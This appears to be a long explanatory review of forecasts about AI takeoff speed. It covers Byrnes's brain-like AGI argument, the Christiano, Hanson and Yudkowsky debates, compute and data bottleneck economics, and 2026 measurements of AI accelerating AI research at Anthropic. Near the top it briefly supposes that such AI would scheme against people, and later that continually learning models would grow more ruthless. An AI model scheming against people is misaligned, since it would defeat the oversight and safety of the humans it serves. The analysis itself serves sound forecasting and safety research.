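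Byrnes expects the new approach to go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence in two years at most. At the fastest, a single training run would take it the whole way, perhaps within a week. He starts counting before AGI, so going from AGI to superintelligence would take only part of this time. The new system would not know everything at first, but it could master an unfamiliar field in about a day. *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that AI of this kind would scheme against people unless researchers first made a conceptual breakthrough, so the suddenness worries him.

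The third premise is a bold guess. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 calculations to train, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10^22. Davidson and Houlden's estimate for a lifetime of human learning is fifty times higher. Memory is also a difficulty, because the brain has an estimated 100 trillion synapses, and storing just one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, thousands of times what a gaming graphics card holds. The brain may not use all its synapses that efficiently, but nobody knows how much of the detail matters.

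Byrnes's argument does not depend on this guess being right. If training took a thousand times more computing power than he guesses, it would take as much as GPT-4 did and cost around ten million dollars at 2025 prices, which thousands of organisations could afford. His expectation that a small, obscure group would build such an AI first would become less plausible, but the hardware needed would still already exist.

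The argument is harder to defend if the second premise is false. A short description of a learning algorithm can omit years of engineering, and the brain may depend on many specialised tricks. Byrnes replies that once researchers understand the broad outline, they can look up the tricks in some 100,000 existing neuroscience papers. That would help only if the papers describe the tricks in a form programmers can use.

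### Whether a weaker version would come first

Christiano argues more generally that before anybody builds a machine that does something very well, somebody usually builds one that does it slightly worse. An AI that is mediocre at improving AI should therefore come before one that is excellent at it. Even the mediocre version would be valuable, so companies would sell it, competitors would improve on it, and the economy would begin to change. Christiano predicted that world output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. At recent growth rates a doubling takes more than twenty years, so even his "slow" takeoff would be extremely fast by historical standards.

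The argument also applies to the advantages that are supposed to take AI past the human level, such as speed, size and the ability to make copies. Developers can use these earlier, to compensate for whatever the AI still does badly. By the time the AI reached human-level performance, it would already have used up much of its advantage.

Byrnes answers that progress can be gradual only if some obstacle is slow to fix. That obstacle would have to let a brain-like system do impressive work but keep it below superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he cannot think of one. But this is weak evidence about a technology that nobody has built, and language models were impressive for years before they became reliable enough for long tasks. Byrnes would attribute that delay to their reliance on imitation, so his answer depends on his premise about how different the new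 AI will be.

He concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly when they could have come much earlier, though he lists exceptions such as wheeled suitcases and the original Bitcoin. He also argues that a weaker brain-like system might have no visible effect, because it would compete with language models that already do the same work better and so would attract few users and little money. Christiano's slightly worse version might then exist without giving the world much warning.

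### Whether one project could pull ahead

The economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky on these questions in 2008, in blog posts later collected as a book. Hanson expected AI to develop as earlier technologies had. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Alexander, 2022) illustrates his view with the path from gears to steam engines to railways, in which many people improved many inventions over decades and each invention led to others. Hanson thought an AI's ability would depend mostly on accumulating many such improvements and a lot of knowledge. He argued that since projects copy and buy from one another, none could easily get far ahead of the rest of the economy.

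Hanson still thinks change could be fast. He describes history as a series of growth modes, each with a much shorter doubling time than the last, and has suggested that in the next one the economy could double within weeks or months. He and Yudkowsky disagreed less about speed than about whether the growth would take place in one system or across the whole world.

Yudkowsky replied that enlarging a mind is different from adding more minds. Four chimpanzees, for example, are no substitute for one human. He also thinks a thousand scientists who exchange papers are no match for one who has read all the papers and can connect their contents directly. If he is right, an AI project could gain more by building one larger system than by trading with its rivals.

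He also argued that a system that improves itself should either fizzle out or explode, because steady growth would require exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. With constant investment, a quantity y grows in a straight line, y = m·t. If y instead raises its own growth rate, it grows exponentially, dy/dt = m·y. But a reader of *Hard Takeoff* pointed out that m can have any value, so y can grow at any speed. The growth models in the previous section support this objection, since over ten doublings they showed no sharp divide between modest acceleration and modest slowdown.

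### What language models have shown so far

The history of language models supports Hanson less than their steady improvement suggests. Earlier research had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed the main innovations of the period from small models and measured the effect. Together, the innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

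Most of the remainder comes from a few innovations whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, identifies two such innovations, the transformer (the network design behind modern language models) and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data. In his invented example, the transformer's advantage over its predecessor is ten times greater at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018. The usual method of measurement would then record a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those years, even if nobody had invented anything since 2018. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost*, from the group that ran the experiments, similarly concludes that much apparent algorithmic progress may be due to growth in computing power rather than many small innovations.

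Byrnes thinks this supports his view, because if a new method gets close to its limits soon after people begin to use it, a brain-like method should not need decades of refinement. But he calls the evidence weak. The experiments cover innovations only up to 2023 and measure training efficiency, which leaves out later changes such as teaching models to reason at length before they answer.

Data has mattered too, and here Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge looks better. In 2019 OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2. A small open model called nanochat, which costs $73 to train, now matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Byrnes roughly guesses that better data accounts for a factor of 8 in this 600-fold saving, the largest of any source, with a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, and 2.5 from tuning the software to the hardware.

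Christiano's prediction has held up well for language models. People used weak chatbots before strong ones, and coding agents that often got stuck before ones that could work for hours. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did find strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, which it attributed to reasoning models. But that acceleration was spread over several generations of products, rather than coming in a single leap.

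Language models have also not gained all their skills at once. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score on Epoch's capabilities index and led on mathematics benchmarks, but not on software engineering. Byrnes sees such unevenness as a sign that language models lack the general ability he has in mind. He notes that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on specialised training data, and he warns against assuming that success in a heavily targeted field such as coding will carry over to everything else.

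Mathematics is the harder case for him. In a March 2026 discussion of his post *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he cited his impression that mathematicians generally thought language models had not produced useful new conceptual frameworks. The August 2026 essay *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* similarly divided AI's results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. That same month, however, an Anthropic model made progress on the distribution of prime numbers. In Scientific American's *No, AI Didn't Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math*, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that the result seemed to supply one.

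If Maynard is right, it is hard to argue that language models only recombine what people have written. Byrnes's main claim is narrower. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, from early 2026, he withdrew his earlier prediction that language models would "plateau" and said that, if pressed, he would admit to some surprise at how much they could do. He still thinks they cannot keep building new concepts on other new concepts for years, as a scientific field does. Even a very hard proof does not test that directly, and further success by language models would not show how quickly a different kind of AI would improve. For these reasons, he thinks their gradual progress does not weaken his takeoff forecast, but their achievements do not support it either.

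### Evidence that would count against each view

If a small project overtook the leading AI systems at most kinds of work without a commercially useful predecessor, that would be evidence against Christiano's view. The evidence against Hanson's would be one system pulling far ahead of its competitors through improvements that were not shared with them, especially if those improvements came from one or two insights.

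Yudkowsky's view is harder to test, because he makes only qualitative predictions and says that the path of a hard takeoff cannot be forecast mathematically. A reader objected that someone who cannot predict the path has no grounds for ruling out a six-month takeoff. But *Hard Takeoff* predicts a discontinuity around the time when AI can do AI theory as human researchers do. If AI takes over that work and capabilities continue to rise steadily for years, the prediction will have failed.

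Byrnes has proposed an experiment on language models. Developers would remove all traces of linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, from a model's training data. After training the model, they would give it linear algebra textbooks and ask it difficult questions that the books do not answer. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail.

Byrnes's reason is that a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, stay fixed while it reads. For each new piece of text it produces, the model passes all the text in front of it through a limited number of processing layers. The ideas in linear algebra build on one another, and Byrnes thinks the chain is too long to work through in one pass. A student would spend weeks on the same textbooks, and her brain would change as she learned, so later chapters would start to make sense. The model could write notes, but Byrnes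 thinks it would understand them no better than the textbooks.

A reader of his post disagreed, arguing that a model could compress several steps of reasoning into one sentence, which its early layers could then use as a starting point for the next step. Training could reward explanations that work well for this purpose. The reader also doubted that automating AI research requires so much new learning, since the relevant fields already have well-developed concepts. If a model passed the test, Byrnes would lose much of his reason to think that superintelligence needs a new kind of AI. If it failed, he would have better evidence about the limits of language models but no evidence about how fast their successor would improve.

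Developers may also get around the limitation. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that long inputs and good external memory can replace changes to the weights for most practical purposes, while *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that methods for updating the weights after training may be closer than people assume. Byrnes doubts that either approach would produce open-ended learning, and says that language models that did achieve it would become more ruthless and less like today's assistants. But companies would probably add such learning to existing products in stages. The ability would then develop in widely used systems, without the sudden rise from obscurity that Byrnes describes, even if he is right about what language models now lack.

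## The case that compute, data and human judgement keep progress gradual

Forecasts of a takeoff within a year assume that a huge supply of AI researchers would make research many times faster. Many economists doubt this because research also depends on chips to test ideas, data to train new models, and people, who still make some of the decisions. If AI multiplies the supply of researchers while these other inputs stay scarce, the scarce inputs will limit how fast research can go.

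Gradual progress in this sense could still be quick. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. AI could keep improving as fast as that growth allows, but the supply of chips would limit its pace.

### How one scarce input limits the rest

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. Suppose a company wants a certain amount of research at the lowest cost. If researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, the company will use σ% more computing power per researcher. Economists call the inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When inputs are complements, no amount of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

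For example, suppose that research output is

output = 2 / (1/compute + 1/labour)

This is the formula for σ = 0.5 when the two inputs have equal weight. One unit of each gives an output of 1. If compute stays at one unit, ten units of labour raise output to 1.82, and a hundred raise it to 1.98. As labour grows, 1/labour shrinks towards zero and output approaches twice the amount of compute, so even unlimited AI labour would only double research output.

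For any σ below 1, the same family of formulas caps output at 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times its starting level. The table shows how much research speeds up when labour grows but compute does not.

| σ | Twice the labour | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 1.4 times | 2.4 times | 3.9 times | 5.7 times |
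| 0.83 | 1.4 times | 2.8 times | 6.0 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 1.4 times | 3.2 times | 10 times | No ceiling |
| 2 | 1.5 times | 4.3 times | 30 times | No ceiling |

The ceiling limits how fast research can proceed, but not how far it can eventually go. But if ideas keep getting harder to find, each doubling of software efficiency will take longer than the last once research reaches its top speed.

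A σ of 0.71 would rule out even the sixfold speed-up of software research needed to fit three years of AI progress into one. This is close to the 0.7 that the economists Oberfield and Raval estimated in 2014 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. Tom Davidson recounts in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that researchers at Epoch used the 0.7 estimate to argue that a software intelligence explosion would end before efficiency had risen tenfold. Estimates of σ from across the economy imply that software research could reach a maximum of between about 2 and 100 times today's speed. Davidson and Houlden's simulations assumed a σ of exactly 1, which puts no ceiling on the speed.

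### Tasks that still need people

The same reasoning applies to the tasks that make up research. The economist Charles Jones uses the term "weak links" for tasks that hold back everything else. If people must still do a step that takes a tenth of a project's time, an AI that finishes all the other steps instantly makes the project only ten times faster. That step might be choosing which experiments to run, or deciding whether a surprising result is real.

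*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this formally. Research consists of many complementary tasks, some of which only people can do. Better technology lets each chip do more AI research and also reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Running more copies of an AI helps only with the tasks it can already do, so research soon reaches a ceiling, which rises only when AI can do more of the tasks. If σ is 0.5, halving the human-only share raises the ceiling fourfold, because half as many tasks need people and the same staff can assign twice as many people to each.

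Weak links can also make an acceleration temporary. Cunningham and colleagues describe a program with two parts that each require compute. If AI can improve only one part, the other soon accounts for nearly all of the compute used, and progress stalls after what they call a growth spurt. A spurt can also end because little improvement remains possible. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

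These arguments apply more to the approach to AGI than to takeoff. An AI that still needs people for part of AI research is not yet an AGI in the sense used here, so human weak links mainly postpone the start of takeoff. They might also make the start more sudden. In the example with σ at 0.5, reducing the human-only share from 10% to 1% raises the ceiling a hundredfold, so automating the last few tasks matters far more than automating the first few. Research would then speed up abruptly unless something else were scarce. Computing power for experiments would still be scarce after full automation, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves that constraint out of its model.

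### What companies' spending shows

AI companies use most of their research computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into the final training runs of its models, and the other 90% into experiments, broadly defined as training that did not directly produce a public model. Researchers have found similar ratios at Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

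A company that spends its research budget well will keep buying an input until the last dollar spent on it adds as much research as a dollar spent on anything else. Under that assumption, an input's share of the budget shows how much research output would rise if the company added a little more of that input. If computing power takes two-thirds of the budget, 1% more computing power raises research output by about two-thirds of 1%.

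Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put computing power's share of research spending at 59% to 75%, with a central figure of two-thirds. Even if σ is 1, better AI then strengthens only labour, the remaining third. This cuts r, the returns to research, to a third, and all their estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models fall below 1. Davidson and Houlden gave labour and compute equal weight. Raising compute's share to two-thirds would alone lower their central r from 1.2 to 0.8.

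But today's budgets only reflect today's mix of inputs. We can't infer from them how useful additional AI researchers would be once a company had a thousand times as many, because that depends on σ.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ for AI research itself. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training compute. They measured how research compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute.

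They did this in two ways. One version treats all research compute alike. The other counts only how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, because researchers may need larger experiments as the models grow. The versions gave contradictory results:

| Data and method | σ if all research compute counts equally | σ if experiments must grow with the largest models |
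|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of their costs rose. Buyers do this when one input can replace another, so the version that counts all compute equally gives a high σ. However, training runs grew faster than chip prices fell, so an experiment near the size of the largest models became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still shifted their spending towards these experiments, as buyers do when they cannot replace an input, so the version based on such experiments gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ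 of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

If σ is below 1, a software intelligence explosion requires each software improvement to make further improvements so much easier to find that even a fixed number of human researchers would produce accelerating progress. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

Their data are too weak to decide between the versions. They had no record of how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the compute used for training, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. That ratio is hard to reconcile with the estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute for experiments that year, although the two figures may define research differently. A constant error in the ratio would not affect σ, but a ratio that changed over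 time would. The assumption also fixes the number of large experiments a company could run, which the second version is meant to track, so Whitfill and Wu warn that this version's estimate could be badly wrong.

They argue that if the first version were correct, adding training compute to the calculation should not have changed the answer. But they had calculated research compute from training compute, so adding training compute could change the answer whichever version was right. A different calculation of compute prices also weakens the first version, because it lowers σ to 0.89, on the other side of the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

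The comparison shows that the disagreement is about whether small experiments remain informative as models grow. Abundant AI labour would be much more useful if they did.

### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

The main innovations of 2012 to 2023 did little for small models, and their benefits seem to have depended heavily on scale. To explain this, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, the older type of network that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computing power than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a more demanding level.

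If the gap kept widening at the same rate, the transformer would have been about 350 times more efficient at the scale of 2023. The 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data would have contributed a further factor of 3.7, and all other innovations together a factor of 2.6, for a combined gain of about 3,400 times. The transformer and the 2022 correction, whose benefits grow with scale, account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

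A software intelligence explosion would run on a fixed stock of chips, so it could not draw on further gains of this kind. Researchers estimate r by comparing software progress with research effort, so if half of that progress came from larger training runs, r is half as large as it appears. Even Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion*, a September 2026 article that expects progress to accelerate, accepts that this could very plausibly block a software explosion. But Davidson and Houlden had already lowered their estimate of r from 3 to 1.7 for a related reason, so halving the 1.7 would partly double-count the same effect.

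The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. In one of Gundlach and colleagues' examples, a series of ever larger models with a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary transformer would seem to improve by 63% a year if researchers compared them with LSTMs.

The study has considerable limits. Its LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 calculations, and its main result extends their trend to runs about 100,000 times larger. Its reconstruction gives an efficiency gain of about 2.1-fold a year, but in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses that the true figure for all training is around tenfold, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. A rate that high would raise estimates of r, because most assumed threefold. Ho weighed this against the dependence on scale and came to think a software explosion less likely, but still possible.

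Other evidence also suggests that large-scale testing matters. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports a University of Chicago team's finding that the improvements that help most at scale need the most computing power to find and validate. But the team's study, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), also confirmed that some innovations help even very small models, and the team expects that more such discoveries could bring progress without more chips.

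### Whether better researchers would need less compute

Davidson argues that factories are a poor guide to AI research. Studies of manufacturing typically cover changes in the ratio of labour to capital of about a factor of two, while a software explosion would change it by factors of thousands. Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods, because firms find new ways to use plentiful labour. AI researchers that think quickly might reorganise their work in days or weeks. These points make 0.7 a weak estimate for AI, but they don't show that the true value is higher.

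Davidson argues more directly that smarter researchers would get more from the same chips, because they could choose better experiments, stop failing ones early, and avoid the bugs that ruin others. After talking to AI researchers, he finds it implausible that unlimited labour of the highest quality would speed up progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that the speed-up would be less than thirtyfold. He therefore puts σ between 0.83 and 1. This is a judgement about systems that do not exist, and he acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a lower maximum speed of progress.

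Early tests of AI research agents show only modest savings. *PrimeScientist* (2026) describes an agent that plans how to divide its effort before it starts. On six research tasks, it matched or beat the results of a comparable agent with 112 attempts instead of 158. If each attempt used the same amount of compute, the same budget would cover about 1.4 times as many experiments. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared repeated runs by the same coding agents and found that runs that used more of their compute budget tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.55. This does not prove that the extra compute helped, because an agent may continue when its search is already going well. Both results are weak evidence of how a far more capable researcher would perform.

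Davidson also points out that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so the number of experiments grows along with the number of AI researchers. In the formula above, doubling both inputs doubles output, whatever the value of σ, and the ceiling disappears. The argument works if researchers can keep learning from models of the same ability. But if they have to experiment on models close to the current best, each experiment still takes a similar share of the company's chips, however efficient the software becomes.

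He answers that large experiments cannot be so important, because the world has been able to run fewer and fewer of them. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the total supply of AI chips, yet measured software progress did not slow. Later results from Gundlach and colleagues weaken this answer. Progress may have held up because the training runs were growing, and they would not keep growing with a fixed stock of chips.

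Small experiments may still lead to discoveries. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* were unsure how far many small experiments could replace large ones. Ho quotes a researcher who helped train GPT-4.5 as saying that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. But Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's growing advantage by looking at the trend across several model sizes, all under 30 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They already knew that the transformer had succeeded, and such trends may not continue, but automated researchers could apply the same method to thousands of new ideas. This would make it easier to find algorithms that work well at scale, though companies would still need large training runs to get the full benefit.

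Davidson adds that only one route to better AI has to avoid the shortage of compute, such as better tools built around existing models or better training data. He concludes that compute would probably not hold back a software explosion until its late stages. But the formula suggests that compute could matter sooner. Davidson and Houlden imagine research labour rising 900-fold at full automation. Ignoring duplicated work, this makes research 30 times faster if σ is 1 but only 10 times faster if σ is 0.83. Both values are within Davidson's range.

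The two sides' forecasts are closer than their arguments. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year, which is roughly the advance Aschenbrenner expected. Ho, who thinks compute will be a strong constraint, gives about a 15% chance of nearly the same event.

### Whether a shortage of data would stop acceleration

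Language models have learned mostly from what people have written, and companies now pay experts to demonstrate their work. An AI that surpassed those experts would have no better human examples to learn from. Forethought argues that this lack of examples would slow a software explosion but not stop it from accelerating.

On this account, the quality of data and the subjects it covers are more serious problems than the amount. The amount matters less because software progress means getting the same ability from less compute and less data, and because researchers can use the same data in many experiments.

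Current models work with the transformer so well because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. If AI invented a replacement, no such material would exist. Models need far more examples than people do, so an AI might match human researchers on familiar methods but fall behind them on its own inventions. Forethought calls this the paradigm tax. An AI company could deal with it by having AI write large and varied training material, or by developing systems that learn from fewer examples.

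Companies can improve the quality of their data today by filtering out poor material or hiring better experts. To get beyond the human level, AI would have to produce better work than any in its training data, for instance by thinking at length about each problem and then training on the results. This is already possible where answers are easy to check, but it is harder than copying an expert and uses more computing power.

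Forethought mainly argues that these handicaps apply about equally at every stage. Suppose the step from human-level AI to somewhat superhuman AI would take four months, and the next step, to superintelligence, one month. If the lack of human data makes each step take 50% longer, they take six months and one and a half months. The second step still takes a quarter as long as the first. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made a software explosion take more than twice as long.

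The arithmetic holds only if the handicap stays constant. In the earlier worked example with r at 1.2, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 7% less time than the one before. If the handicap grew by 7% with every doubling, progress would no longer accelerate. It might well grow in areas where checking an answer requires an experiment, because AI would need ever more computing power to produce examples better than its own. Forethought suggests that the handicap might instead shrink. If better data has been getting steadily harder to produce as it nears the human level, past progress already reflects that drag, which might disappear once AI had passed that level. Forethought offers no measurement that would decide between these possibilities.

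Data has mattered in the past. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of the published training methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient over the period, while better models and training methods made it 3.7 times more efficient. The two gains were mostly independent.

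This result gives some support to both sides. Most of the datasets were selections from the same collection of web pages, and developers can improve such a selection only so far. A reader of Epoch AI's newsletter expects companies to have spent tens of billions of dollars on training material before they automate AI research, which would leave fewer easy gains. But Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could do much of this work by testing which datasets produce better models. That would take many experiments, so developers could run short of compute instead of data. Patel and Han also caution that larger models may benefit less from careful selection, and that they measured performance on ten fairly easy sets of questions.

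### Experiments that could decide the matter

Ho and Whitfill argue that further modelling of the existing data will achieve little, and that researchers should run experiments instead. They propose measuring how much software progress comes from data, testing whether algorithms discovered in small training runs also work in large ones, and giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets to see how much each group discovers.

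Researchers have started on two of these. Patel and Han measured the contribution of data, and Gundlach and colleagues compared a few algorithms at several sizes. Both worked at scales far below those of leading models.

The experiment with random budgets would test the economists' argument most directly, but in September 2026 it was still on Cunningham and colleagues' list of data they would like AI companies to provide. Ideally, they would also vary the amount of research labour, but they note that this would be expensive and suggest using AI systems in place of human researchers. A cheaper alternative is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

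Doubling the labour may not reveal much about σ. In the table above, it speeds up research by 33% if σ is 0.5, by 41% if it is 1, and by 46% if it is 2, and few managers could estimate their own progress precisely enough to tell these apart. With 100 times the labour, research is 2, 10 or 30 times as fast, so even a rough estimate could distinguish them. A company can run that experiment with 100 times as many AI agents, though it couldn't hire 100 times as many people.

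The tools for such a test now exist. *RSIGym* (2026) describes an environment in which an AI agent has a fixed budget for producing data, training models and evaluating them. Experimenters can change only the budget. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of research judgement, gives each AI researcher 40 hours on one advanced chip, a limit that experimenters could also vary. To estimate σ, experimenters would have to vary the number of agents, or the time each one spends thinking, separately from the compute available for experiments.

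A test on small models would not settle whether experiments must grow with the models that companies want to improve. Finding out would require repeating the test at several sizes, up to the largest training runs, and Ho and Whitfill point out that very few organisations have enough chips to do so.

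## How strongly AI speeds up its own development today

AI companies already use their own models for AI research, so they have some direct evidence of how strong the feedback is. Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures in 2026. Most measure how much work AI does or how well it does particular tasks. The length of takeoff depends on how much faster AI improves as a result, which is harder to measure.

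### What Anthropic and OpenAI have measured

By May 2026, Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, its coding agent. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024.

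Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Some of the extra code also does work that people would have left undone. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated the work would have taken a person four years. Since nobody would have spent four years on those errors, the fixes were probably worth much less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

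Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, nevertheless thinks the line count implies a considerable gain. If the new code is as good and concise as the old, every standard economic model Kwa tried implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' productivity. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

Anthropic also surveyed its research teams in March 2026, and 130 people estimated how much they produced with a model called Mythos Preview compared with no AI. The median estimate was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. In METR's own survey, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times.

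Controlled trials would be more convincing, but they are becoming harder to run. They usually compare how long developers take to complete a task with and without AI. METR (2026) notes that many developers now have agents working on several tasks at once, which makes the time for any one task hard to interpret.

In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, in a statement quoted by Cunningham and colleagues. A share cannot exceed 100%, so it was at most 1% at the start of the year. Any estimate based on data from before 2026 therefore describes a period when AI did very little of the research.

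### Whether AI can choose what to research

AI is best at research when someone else has set the goal and the result is easy to check. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system as much as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. These results show rapid improvement on the same task, but they do not mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster, because the size of the gains depends on how inefficient the original code was.

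In another experiment, Claude agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

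The evidence is weaker for AI's research taste, its ability to choose good problems and experiments. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It gave models only the session up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated Mythos Preview's suggestion as better 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025.

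Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so the result doesn't show that the model has better judgement than researchers. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If those two rates held for all decisions, the model would beat the researcher overall only if researchers took wrong turns more than about two-thirds of the time. The test is better evidence of improvement between models, and of how useful a second opinion might be to a researcher who is stuck.

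Outside studies are also mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite one in which reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones, and another that found weaknesses in AI's research taste and execution. In AI companies' own tests, models outperform people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging.

Anthropic argues that AI can accelerate research even if it never acquires good research taste. Most progress comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it. If AI does that work, people can direct much more of it. Anthropic estimates that setting the direction is only a single-digit percentage of the work. Other steps still limit the gain, and Anthropic says human review of code has already become a bottleneck.

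### How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

The most direct evidence on the pace of progress comes from outside Anthropic. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

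METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times, perhaps because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models.

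METR's team is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. If so, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. AI helps mainly by assisting researchers. According to a summary by Globaia, it cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

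Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The change of pace does not establish its cause either. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. AI was doing little AI research then, so a new training method can produce an acceleration of this size without AI speeding up its own development. But METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so it already includes nearly all of that faster period, and the doubling at Anthropic came on top of it.

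A factor of two is also the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's safety policy, if AI is plausibly the cause. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

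Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her essay calculates how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the pace of progress:

1. Capabilities depend on software and on training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widens this to between 2 and 3 times, because both the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain.
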